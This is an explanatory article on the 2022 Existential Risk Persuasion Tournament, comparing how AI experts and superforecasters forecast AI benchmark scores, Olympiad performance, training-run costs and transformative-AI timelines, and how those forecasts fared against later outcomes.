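# How AI experts and superforecasters differed on near-term AI progress in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

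## How the tournament worked and who took part

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a four-month forecasting study of threats to humanity and the trends that might contribute to them, including AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make forecasts and how they could improve them, ran it from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were experts on AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons, climate change or long-run risk in general. The other 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-run forecasts in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments, which dealt mostly with geopolitics and economics. Both groups estimated the chance that AI, a pandemic or a nuclear war would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. They also forecast nearer-term outcomes, some of which are now known, such as the scores of AI models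 on standard tests and the cost of training the largest model.

### Why two groups, and why near-term questions

In an interview, Ezra Karger, an economist and FRI's research director, said the project began in the summer of 2021 (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, and many people cited its table of estimated risks to humanity, although the estimates were Ord's alone. Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock looked for a systematic survey covering all of these risks and could not find one.

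The organizers wanted two groups because each had what FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) called a "distinctive" claim to knowledge. The superforecasters' claim rested on their record on questions that resolve within about two years, and the experts' on their knowledge of the subject. In the interview, Karger said that a record of accuracy is evidence of good judgment, and that most experts have no such record. But he also said that if AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier can follow it, a record built on elections and gold prices may not carry over. Neither argument was conclusive, because nobody had a record on questions about 2100.

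The near-term questions were partly an attempt to get past a trade-off between rigour and relevance, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock described in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* in March 2022, three months before the tournament began. Forecasts about 2024 can be scored quickly but may have little bearing on catastrophe. Forecasts about 2100 plainly matter, but hardly any participants will live to see them scored. The paper proposed clusters of short-run questions as early-warning indicators. Their answers should correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and only weakly with one another, so that each adds something new. FRI also planned to compare each person's accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050. If the people who did well on 2024 also did well on 2030, that would be some reason to trust their forecasts for later dates.

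### The four stages

Everyone had to answer the core questions about existential risk. Participants also received a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions and could answer more, and a few answered all of them. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the XPT's forecasts of biological catastrophe, gives a total of 59 questions. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives 172, presumably because it counts each date within a question separately.

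In the first stage, participants worked alone and submitted forecasts before seeing anyone else's. In the second, FRI put superforecasters and experts on separate teams and mixed the experts' fields, so an AI researcher could share a team with a nuclear weapons specialist. Teammates discussed the questions on an online platform and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, FRI merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members debated the questions and revised their forecasts again. In the fourth, participants saw the other teams' forecasts and could update their own one last time.

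Participants explained their forecasts in writing throughout the tournament, producing more than five million words. Each team combined its members' reasons in a shared wiki. According to Bridget Williams, writing with FRI, each wiki had to contain the strongest argument for the team's median forecast, the arguments for plausible lower and higher forecasts, and the main disagreements and uncertainties. The wikis are the best evidence of why people forecast as they did, but they are still summaries. FRI's staff then summarised them again for publication, as Karger pointed out in the interview.

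Karger followed the debate as it happened and thought some exchanges were excellent, while others resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. One participant, commenting on FRI's announcement, remembered a team of about a dozen people with mostly anonymous usernames, and waits of more than a week for feedback. Karger later concluded that FRI had asked too many questions.

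Too few people answered the short-run AI progress questions at both the start and the end for FRI to measure any change, so it published only the final forecasts. Nobody knows whether four months of discussion brought the two groups closer on benchmark scores or training costs. FRI did have the data for long-run risk from AI, and a wide gap remained between the groups on that question.

### What FRI paid for

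For questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030, FRI set money aside and promised bonuses for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the best expected result when they report their honest beliefs. Under the Brier score, the best-known example, a forecaster who reports probability *p* receives a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not. If the forecaster believes the probability is *q*, the expected penalty is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on *p*, and it is smallest when *p* = *q*, so reporting a probability above or below *q* reduces the expected bonus.

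This does not work for questions about 2100, because a small bonus payable in 78 years would not motivate forecasters. For the long-run questions, FRI used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting other forecasters' answers. In the basic version that Karger and colleagues described, the organisers randomly divide skilled forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. The organisers can score these predictions within days. The argument for the method comes from game theory. If a forecaster expects the other team to study the question carefully and report its best estimate, the forecaster's best guess at that team's answer will usually be a careful estimate of the truth, and nobody gains by deviating alone. The rules have to prevent forecasters from matching answers in other ways, such as colluding or all settling on a round number without studying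 the question.

It matters whose answers people are predicting. Karger gave the example of predicting a random New York passer-by's view of a complicated question, where a sensible forecaster might just say 50%. If forecasters believe a group is biased, the payment rewards them for predicting that bias.

FRI's researchers had tested reciprocal scoring on 1,500 members of the public, in three groups of 500. One group gave its opinions on short-run questions, one was paid for accuracy, and one was paid for predicting what a panel of superforecasters would say. Both paid groups beat the unpaid one and did about equally well. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) adds that people under reciprocal scoring spent as long on the questions and consulted as many sources as people paid for accuracy. It also fairly objects that this was not quite a test of reciprocal scoring,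 because participants predicted the answers of a separately recruited panel rather than one another's.

For long-run questions in the XPT, each participant gave a personal belief, a prediction of the superforecasters' answer, and a prediction of the experts' answer. No money was attached to the personal beliefs, which make up most of FRI's published risk figures. The headline forecasts of AI catastrophe therefore carried no direct reward for accuracy, unlike the near-term AI forecasts.

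Another set of prizes, paid in cash, went to the people whose comments and rationales team members voted most useful.

### From one person's answer to a group median

Many of the AI questions asked for a quantity. A typical one, Question 46, quoted in FRI's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, asked for the cost of the compute (the computation that goes into training a model) behind the largest AI experiment as of the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Forecasters gave the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of what they expected for each date, making fifteen numbers in all. The 5th percentile is the amount that the forecaster thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below. The true value is as likely to be above the 50th percentile as below it, and has a 5% chance of being above the 95th.

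FRI then took the median across the group, separately for each percentile. If five people gave 50th percentiles of $20 million, $30 million, $40 million, $100 million and $1 billion for some date, the group's median forecast would be $40 million, even if the highest answer were $1 trillion instead. Similarly, the group's 95th percentile is the median of its members' 95th percentiles. It reflects how uncertain a typical member felt rather than how much the members disagreed, so a group can have narrow ranges even when its members disagree widely.

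### The experts, and how few of them answered

FRI's own publications disagree about the head count. FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the introduction to a series of forum posts, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and several posts in the series repeat this. The full report has it the other way round, and its breakdown by field settles the matter:

| Field | Experts |
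|---|---|
| AI | 32 |
| Long-run risks in general | 15 |
| Biological risks | 12 |
| Nuclear weapons | 12 |
| Climate change | 9 |
| Total | 80 |

FRI recruited experts by writing to organisations working on existential risk, university departments and company laboratories, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements. AI experts were the largest group because AI had the most questions. The successful applicants ranged from well-published researchers at leading AI laboratories to graduate students and think-tank staff.

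Karger called the experts a convenience sample, meaning people who were available and willing, and did not claim that they represented AI experts at large. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But Karger suggested that the most worried experts might have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters turned down the invitation because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who joined may have been more worried than most superforecasters.

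FRI's results use two overlapping expert groups. *AI domain experts* are the 32 AI experts when they answer questions about AI. *All experts* means every expert who answered the question, whatever their field, so it includes a climate scientist's forecast of a benchmark score. FRI often reports the larger group because only about five to nine AI domain experts answered many of the AI questions, compared with about 30 superforecasters. Attrition explains part of this gap. A reader commenting on the announcement cited dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. If the AI experts dropped out at the same rate as the other experts, about 16 remained, and each had been assigned only some of the questions.

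The tournament's AI experts were not a random sample of all AI experts. Even if they had been, five to nine answers would give only a rough estimate of the median view in that population. With five answers, the range from lowest to highest would have about a 94% chance of containing the population median, so being reasonably confident would require quoting the entire range. (The range misses only if all five answers fall on the same side of the median, which has probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16.) With nine answers, the range would still have a 96% chance after dropping the highest and lowest. With 30 superforecasters, the middle twelve answers are enough for the same confidence.

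A median from so few people reflects only the views of a handful of AI specialists, and one more participant could shift it noticeably. If the specialists differ from the superforecasters in the same direction on many questions, that is better evidence of a real difference than a gap on any one question. It is still weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the same few people probably answered each time. The "all experts" figures are steadier, but they combine the AI specialists' forecasts with those of experts who worked on something other than AI, who made up 48 of the 80.

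### Publication and timing

FRI published the full results in July 2023 as *Forecasting Existential Risks: Evidence from a Long-Run Forecasting Tournament*, a report of more than 750 pages. In 2025, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues published a much shorter, peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. Later that year, FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* was the first to check the forecasts against outcomes, scoring 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

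The forecasts predate all of these publications. Participants made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

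## Forecasts of benchmark scores and the Mathematical Olympiad gold medal

AI experts and superforecasters in the XPT predicted the best score that any AI model would reach on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, three benchmarks, or fixed sets of problems for comparing models. They also predicted when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's strongest secondary-school mathematicians. All four questions now have outcomes, and AI did better on each than either group had thought likely.

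### The tests, and the best scores in mid-2022

MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and models must work out the answers rather than pick them from a list. Ajeya Cotra wrote in *Language models surprised us* (2023) that most college-educated adults would get well under half of the problems right. The benchmark's creators tested computer science undergraduates, who scored between 40% and 90%. Matthew Barnett, replying to Cotra, thought she had exaggerated the difficulty, because many of the problems are routine and the students had one hour to solve 20 of them by hand. In early 2021 the best model scored about 7%. The creators noted that larger models did only slightly better, and concluded that substantial progress would need new algorithms. By the end of June 2022 the best score was 50%.

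MMLU has multiple-choice questions on a wide range of school, university and professional subjects, some from practice papers for American exams. Guessing gives a score of about 25%, and an expert in every subject would score about 90%. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020, and the best model of June 2022 scored 68%. QuALITY is a reading test with multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. When it was released at the end of 2021, the best model tested on it answered 55% of the questions correctly, and people answered about 93% correctly.

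The Olympiad is harder than any of these. Contestants have two days to write full proofs for six problems, so a correct final answer earns few points without a proof.

### The Hypermind contest of 2021

A year before the XPT, another group of forecasters had underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, whose student Dan Hendrycks had led the work on both benchmarks, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind in mid-2021. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH to be about 13% by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the result was 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was 68%. They overestimated progress on a test of robustness in image recognition.

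Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH would have been less accurate. The Hypermind forecasters also predicted a score of 52% by 2025, which he found surprisingly high at the time.

Almost the whole jump on MATH came from one model, Google's Minerva, which appeared a day before the contest's deadline. Google had trained a large language model further on mathematical text, had it write out its working, and took the most common answer from many solutions to each problem. The best published score before Minerva was about 7%, so two days before the deadline a forecast of 13% would have looked slightly optimistic. The forecasters' central estimate was arguably reasonable, but they were wrong to give almost no probability to a sudden jump on a benchmark that few research groups had yet tried hard to solve.

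### What the two groups forecast in the XPT

Minerva appeared just as the XPT was starting. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) gives the AI domain experts' final median forecast for MATH in 2024 as 80%, with a 95th percentile of 95%. Steinhardt's own forecast, registered in July 2022, had almost the same median, 80.7%. The superforecasters had a lower median and a wider range.

The superforecasters had started much lower, with a first-stage 95th percentile for MATH of only 55%, barely above Minerva's existing score. Steinhardt attributed this to their missing the Minerva result, perhaps for lack of time, and thought the experts might have done better simply because they had heard of it. By the final stage, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts considerably. During the discussion, one participant had cited Steinhardt's account of the Hypermind contest as "a warning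 to not underestimate future progress". But so few people answered at both stages that the rise does not show that discussion persuaded anyone.

A forecaster who took part in both Hypermind and the XPT said in a comment on Steinhardt's post that they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

Accounts differ on the target date of the benchmark forecasts. Steinhardt, working from the published forecasts, gives 2024 and 2030, but FRI described them in a September 2025 thread on X as forecasts for June 2025. 2024 seems more likely than 2025 because it matches the tournament's other short-run questions. FRI may have given the later date because mid-2025 was the cut-off for its accuracy report. The difference matters a little because scores were rising quickly, so judging a 2024 forecast by a 2025 score would make the forecaster look more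 pessimistic than they were.

### Steinhardt's early verdict

By June 2023, GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on MMLU, and a version that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics had the best score on MATH, 69.6%. A paper in August 2023 reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could run code. If that counted, AI had already passed the experts' median forecast for 2024. Readers of Steinhardt's post disagreed about whether it should count, because the contests that supplied the problems do not allow calculators.

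Steinhardt could not yet check forecasts for 2024, so he compared them with the then-current forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, which had an extra year of information. The Metaculus medians for 2024 were 88.9% on MATH and 90.2% on MMLU. Its forecasts implied a 15% chance that the MATH score would exceed the experts' 95th percentile and a 25% chance that it would exceed the superforecasters', compared with the intended 5%. For MMLU, the chances were 30% and 50%. This suggests that both groups, especially the superforecasters, underestimated the chance of very high scores.

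Steinhardt ranked the XPT's AI experts below Metaculus and himself, but above the XPT's superforecasters and the Hypermind forecasters. Cotra concluded from this that machine-learning researchers had done reasonably well. Steinhardt had changed his mind since the previous year, when he guessed from informal conversations that most such researchers would do worse than the Hypermind forecasters. He suggested that researchers who volunteer for a tournament may be better forecasters than their colleagues, and that people take more care over a written forecast with some money attached.

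Steinhardt's review of his own forecast also helps explain why so many people guessed too low. He had listed several possible sources of improvement on MATH and expected only some to materialise, but most did. He attributed about 8 points of the gain between Minerva and the 69.6% result to training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, 5 to a larger model, 4 to a better balance between model size and data, and 2 to more data overall. He subtracted a point because the new model had seen less specialised mathematical text. None of these improvements needed a breakthrough, and a forecaster who considered each one separately and found it small or uncertain could easily have underestimated their combined effect.

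Researchers who forecast benchmark scores well could still fail to foresee what models would be useful for. Cotra pointed to a mid-2022 survey of machine-learning experts by AI Impacts, a research group that studies expectations about AI. The experts thought it would take years for AI to write an essay for a high-school history class, but ChatGPT could do it within months of the survey.

### FRI's scoring in September 2025

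FRI later worked out how much probability each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | AI domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Observed score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Observed score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Observed score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The last outcome occurred in July 2025, when AI systems achieved gold-level scores on that year's Olympiad problems. They were not contestants and received no medals, but FRI counted the result. Both probabilities are far below 50%, so the typical forecaster in either group expected the first gold medal after 2025.

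FRI had to work out the benchmark probabilities from the participants' percentiles. Suppose a forecaster's 75th percentile for MMLU was 82% and the 95th percentile was 90%, which means a 25% chance of a score above 82% and a 5% chance of one above 90%. If the actual score was 86%, halfway between the two, a straight line between them gives a 15% chance of a score at least that high. If the actual score was above the 95th percentile, the forecaster gave a score that high less than a 5% chance, but any more exact figure depends on an assumption about the shape of the tail.

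On this reading, the experts' forecasts for the three benchmarks were not badly wrong, because even a well-calibrated forecaster should see a result in the top quarter of his or her range a quarter of the time. The superforecasters' record is worse, since all four outcomes fell in roughly the top fifth of what they expected. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would see this about once in 600 tries. But the same improvements in language models raised the scores on all four, so the results are closer to one large surprise than four separate ones. The experts' lead also rests on a few people's answers.

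### Why the experts were no more accurate overall

Across the 38 questions that had resolved, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was not statistically significant, at 0.18 standard deviations, or about the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile. A sample of the educated public was far less accurate, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

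The four AI outcomes above make up only about a tenth of the 38, and the experts' advantage on them was smaller than it looks. A forecaster who gave Olympiad gold an 8.6% chance would receive a Brier penalty of 0.84, and one who gave it 2.3% would receive 0.95. Both scores are very poor, since the worst possible penalty is 1.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on two questions about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Specialists in both fields expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate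 on climate technology. Two climate questions are not many, and different specialists answered in each field, but the pattern makes it unclear how much of the AI experts' success came from knowing the subject and how much from general optimism about the technology they work on.

Many of the remaining questions could hardly show a difference in accuracy between the groups, because they asked about unlikely events that did not happen. If one forecaster gives such an event a 1% chance and another gives it 3%, their Brier penalties are 0.0001 and 0.0009, both negligible compared with the penalty for a badly wrong AI forecast.

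This also explains why individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The "no change" rule would have failed badly on MATH, where it meant forecasting that scores would stay near 50%. But it does very well on rare events and slow-moving quantities, and the 38 questions included many of both.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups. But FRI found only weak evidence that these medians beat the "no change" rule, and no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation.

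### Have forecasters caught up?

More recent forecasts of benchmark scores have come closer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped analyse a survey in which 421 people forecast results for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated progress on a test of fixing real software faults (forecast 88%, result 80.9%) and underestimated it on a set of cybersecurity tasks (forecast 62%, result 82%). But they were forecasting only a year ahead, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Even this group expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach only $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion.

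FRI's successor to the XPT's AI questions is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has repeatedly surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed in the first three rounds. Where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress, but the overall difference was slight. Both the experts and the public expected further gains on FrontierMath. The median expert forecast a score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public forecast 50%.

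The LEAP experts disagreed widely among themselves. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. But a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

By mid-2026, the superforecasters expected some milestones sooner than the experts did. In June, FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave forecasts of when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. The superforecasters were also slightly earlier on a longer-run milestone, which they expected in 2047 and the experts in 2050.

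The superforecasters may have learned from their misses on questions like those in the XPT. Some of the gap may also have closed because FRI was asking different experts. Many of the XPT's AI experts had volunteered from circles already concerned about AI risk, whereas LEAP recruited 339 prominent people, including leading computer scientists, staff of AI companies, economists and policy specialists.

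## Forecasts of training compute and the cost of the largest training run

Developers raised benchmark scores partly by training models with more compute. The XPT included four questions about how long they would keep doing so, covering the compute used in the largest AI experiment (Question 45), its cost (46), the price of computing hardware (47) and the efficiency of training (48). Both groups expected the cost of the largest experiment to grow much more slowly than it had in the past, and the superforecasters' median for 2024 was probably already too low when they submitted it.

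### What the groups forecast

Question 45 measured compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, the number a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. A similar question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, *maximum compute used in ai training*, has resolved at 31,700 petaFLOPS-days for one date and 321,000 for another. The median forecast for a future date is 71.9 million petaFLOPS-days.

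The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast for the cost of the largest training run in 2024 (Question 46) was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among all experts. Between 14 and 19 experts answered the relevant questions, but only 5 to 7 of them specialised in AI, and about a third of the experts specialised in neither AI nor long-run risk.

Ajeya Cotra puts the two groups' forecasts for 2030 at about $100 million to $180 million, with superforecasters at the bottom of that range, but doesn't separate AI domain experts from all experts. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, an analysis Hadshar wrote with FRI, reports that the superforecasters' median doubled every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050. Starting from $35 million in 2024, that gives a median of about $300 million in 2050 (35 × 2^(26/8.4)). The same calculation gives about $50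 million for their 5th percentile and $1 billion for their 95th, so a typical superforecaster saw only a 5% chance that any training run in 2050 would cost more than about $1 billion.

The experts' forecasts had started much higher. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Cotra's post, pointed out that in FRI's full report the experts' cost forecasts fell after discussion by more than the superforecasters' rose. Finnveden, who also did not say which group of experts this was, thought the experts' first figures were already too low and their final ones much worse. Part of the fall may only reflect who answered at each stage. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who expected advanced AI much sooner than most of the participants, saw the episode as a sign of groupthink among superforecasters. But the experts moved furthest, and they may simply have been convinced by the detailed arguments they had read for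 low figures.

### Why the teams expected low spending

Most of the low forecasts were based on the cost of recent models, multiplied by a modest factor. One team wrote that costs had been "stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years", and put AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 game-playing system, in the same range as PaLM, Google's 2022 large language model.

Another team compared those costs with a trend OpenAI had reported in 2018, in which the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every few months. The team calculated that if the trend had continued, the largest experiment of 2021 would have cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion, but GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. It also used a note by AI Impacts to work out that the cost would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024 on this trend, more than the biggest companies' entire budgets. This was a good argument against the 2018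 trend but a much weaker one against rapid growth in general, since later analysis with more data still showed compute doubling about every six months.

Several teams thought that training data would run short. DeepMind's 2022 work on Chinchilla, a language model, suggested that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text used to train them. One team inferred that there would not be enough text for models with more than about 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and that GPT-4 would "likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla". But training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. A smaller model trained on more text can use just as much compute, so a limit on model size would limit compute only if the supply of text also stopped growing.

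The teams also expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset the growing size of models, and one team predicted that costs would level off or even fall after 2030. Costs would do so if developers wanted a model of fixed ability at the lowest price, but developers competing to have the best model are more likely to spend the savings on a bigger run.

Participants also cited 2022 news that Meta and Google were cutting costs. One suggestion was that researchers had been showing off and that companies were "about to come to their senses". Participants also suggested that developers would avoid runs longer than a few months, which might limit the cost of any one experiment, and that future systems might consist of many separately trained parts.

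A few people argued for lower figures because the most expensive experiments might be secret. Finnveden noted that this was irrelevant because the question also counted unreleased models.

### The case for high spending

Participants who gave high forecasts expected AI to earn more money and companies to reinvest it. They also cited competition between firms "with deep pockets" and a possible national or international project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Large Hadron Collider. One participant gave an extremely large forecast for the distant future because they thought AI might set off explosive economic growth.

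According to one team, the high forecasts followed the approach of Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, which started from what companies could afford. The largest technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and had market values approaching $1 trillion, and Cotra thought they might borrow 10% to 50% of that value for a sufficiently promising project. A company could then spend hundreds of billions of dollars on one AI project by 2040. Cotra guessed that the whole project would cost two to ten times as much as the compute for its final training run, which put that run at about $100 billion. Growing from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 requires spending to double roughly every two years.

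The superforecasters' medians for 2030 and 2050 imply that the largest training run in 2040 would cost between $100 million and $300 million, at least 300 times less than Cotra's figure. Much of this difference probably comes from a disagreement about AI rather than budgets. Cotra's calculation assumes that a company believes it can train a model that would transform the economy. Someone who doubts that has little reason to expect anyone to borrow hundreds of billions of dollars to try.

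Cotra's short-run forecasts had not been reliable either. In the 2020 report, Cotra considered it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million training run by the end of that year and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. In 2022, after technology shares fell, Cotra thought a $1 billion run by 2025 had become somewhat less likely, but by August 2023 expected one again. The XPT's participants had good reason to distrust forecasts of explosive growth, but their own forecasts were too low.

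### How far the forecasts were below the trend

Epoch's Direct Approach, a forecasting model that the research group released in May 2023, assumes that spending on the largest run will grow by between 34% and 91% a year. This is an 80% interval based on past costs. From the superforecasters' $35 million, six years of growth gives:

- at 34% a year, 35 × 1.34⁶, or about $200 million;
- at 91.4% a year, 35 × 1.914⁶, or about $1.7 billion.

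Even the slower rate gives twice the superforecasters' median for 2030.

Ben Cottier of Epoch also estimated that the cost of training machine-learning systems in general had roughly tripled each year from 2009 to 2022. At that rate, $35 million becomes about $30 billion in six years. It is not obvious which trend a forecaster should have extended, but the whole range, from $200 million to $30 billion, is above what either group forecast for 2030.

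FRI calculated that the groups' forecasts implied annual growth between 2024 and 2050 of 6.4% to 11% for superforecasters and 5.7% to 19.5% for all experts. These ranges understate the forecasters' uncertainty about growth, because FRI compared the 5th percentile for 2024 with the 5th percentile for 2050, and likewise for the 95th. Growth from the superforecasters' median for 2024 to their 5th and 95th percentiles for 2050 would be about 1% and 14% a year. The upper figure is still less than half of Epoch's lower bound.

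The superforecasters' medians imply that spending would grow by about 19% a year up to 2030 and by less than 6% a year afterwards, a slowdown that averages over 26 years don't show. Even the faster growth before 2030 is below Epoch's range.

### What training runs have cost

GPT-4 provides the earliest check. Cottier estimated that its training compute cost $43 million, and FRI also cites an Epoch estimate of $50 million for a run in August 2022. If either is right, the largest run had already cost more than $35 million when the superforecasters gave that figure as their median for the end of 2024. In October 2022, GPT-4 was unreleased and its cost was not public. But Microsoft's 2019 investment of $1 billion in OpenAI was publicly known, and it was nearly thirty times the superforecasters' median.

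The all-experts median of $60 million was only slightly above the cost of GPT-4, leaving little room for further growth. At 34% a year, the bottom of Epoch's range, the cost of a training run would rise from $50 million to $60 million in under eight months. Epoch projected that the largest run of 2023 would cost $61 million, and another year of growth within its range would bring that to between $82 million and $117 million in 2024.

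More recent figures for companies' total spending are much larger, but they measure something different from Question 46, which left out salaries, data, smaller preliminary experiments and the computers that run finished models for customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, and that its compute spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. A company's total spending can grow this fast even if the cost of its largest run does not, for instance if the company is serving many more customers.

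Still, the total allows a rough test of the forecasts for 2030. If Anthropic's largest training run took 2% of that spending, it cost more than $180 million, the top of the range that Cotra gave for the two groups. A smaller share would be surprising, so a run has very probably passed both groups' 2030 medians four years early. FRI's 2025 summary of its accuracy results does not include a score for the cost question.

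### Hardware prices and training efficiency

The amount of computation that goes into a model depends partly on cost. A developer can also get more operations per dollar, or need fewer operations for the same result.

In Question 47, FRI asked forecasters for the lowest price of one gigaFLOPS, or a billion operations a second, on a widely used processor. Hadshar converted the superforecasters' median for 2024 to about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. In 2022 Cotra had forecast 3.8 × 10¹⁸ for 2025, about five times as many. Part of the difference arises because FRI asked for the retail price, while Cotra allowed for discounts of a half to two-thirds for big companies. But Epoch estimated in 2023 that the best chips already delivered about 4.2 × 10¹⁸, six times the superforecasters' median and nearly three times the most optimistic end of their range.

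At least one team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data, and that many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article. As a result, they predicted future prices higher than those already available.

Multiplying the superforecasters' $35 million by 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar gives about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 280,000 petaFLOPS-days, for the largest run of 2024. This is not their answer to Question 45, because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the product. But it shows how the errors compound, since six times as many operations per dollar means the same money buys six times as much compute.

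Question 48 was about the compute needed to train image-recognition models. By 2019, researchers needed 44 times less compute to train a model that matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 neural network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The superforecasters expected the compute needed to halve every 1.6 years between 2024 and 2030, a 13-fold improvement, while continuing the 2012–2019 trend would give about 26-fold. Some participants doubted that anyone would keep working on the problem, since researchers were more interested in very large models. Others thought there might be a hard limit to how little compute a good image classifier needs.

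In December 2022, after the tournament closed, Epoch researchers published an estimate that the compute needed in computer vision had been halving every nine months. If the estimate is right, the participants started from a trend that was too slow, and most assumed it would slow further.

### What the forecasts imply in two models of AI timelines

FRI put these forecasts into two models of when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive. TAI broadly means AI that changes the economy as profoundly as the industrial revolution did, although the definition varies across the models and the XPT's own survey. Both models start with an estimate of the compute needed to train such an AI, then project how much compute a developer could obtain each year, given spending, hardware prices and algorithms.

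Cotra's 2020 model estimates the requirement from biology. Its "biological anchors" include the computing power of the human brain, the computation a person's brain performs over a lifetime, and the computation performed by all of evolution. The Direct Approach instead extrapolates scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's training compute and its performance. For the Direct Approach, FRI replaced Epoch's figures for spending and algorithmic progress with the XPT's and kept everything else:

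| Direct Approach output | Epoch's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | All experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year of TAI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance of TAI by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Chance of TAI by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Chance of TAI by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

The figures are averages of five runs, because the model's output varies slightly between runs. (Elsewhere in the post, FRI gives the chances by 2070 as 35% and 46%. The 35% figure is the superforecaster result from Cotra's model, so it is probably a copying error.) Spending growth affects the results most, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The starting cost has little effect, so correcting only the 2024 forecasts would barely change the results.

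With Cotra's own inputs, the biological anchors model gives a 46% chance that enough compute for transformative AI (TAI) will be attainable by 2050. With the superforecasters' medians for spending, hardware and efficiency, it gives about 20%, and the implied median date for TAI moves from 2050 to about 2090. Spending growth has the largest influence. Doubling every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, multiplies spending by 64 in fifteen years, while doubling every 8.4 years multiplies it by about 3.4. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about efficiency, as she had reasoned that progress towards TAI would be slower than progress on a narrow task like ImageNet. Hadshar adjusted the superforecasters' figure in a similar way and found that it made little difference to the result.

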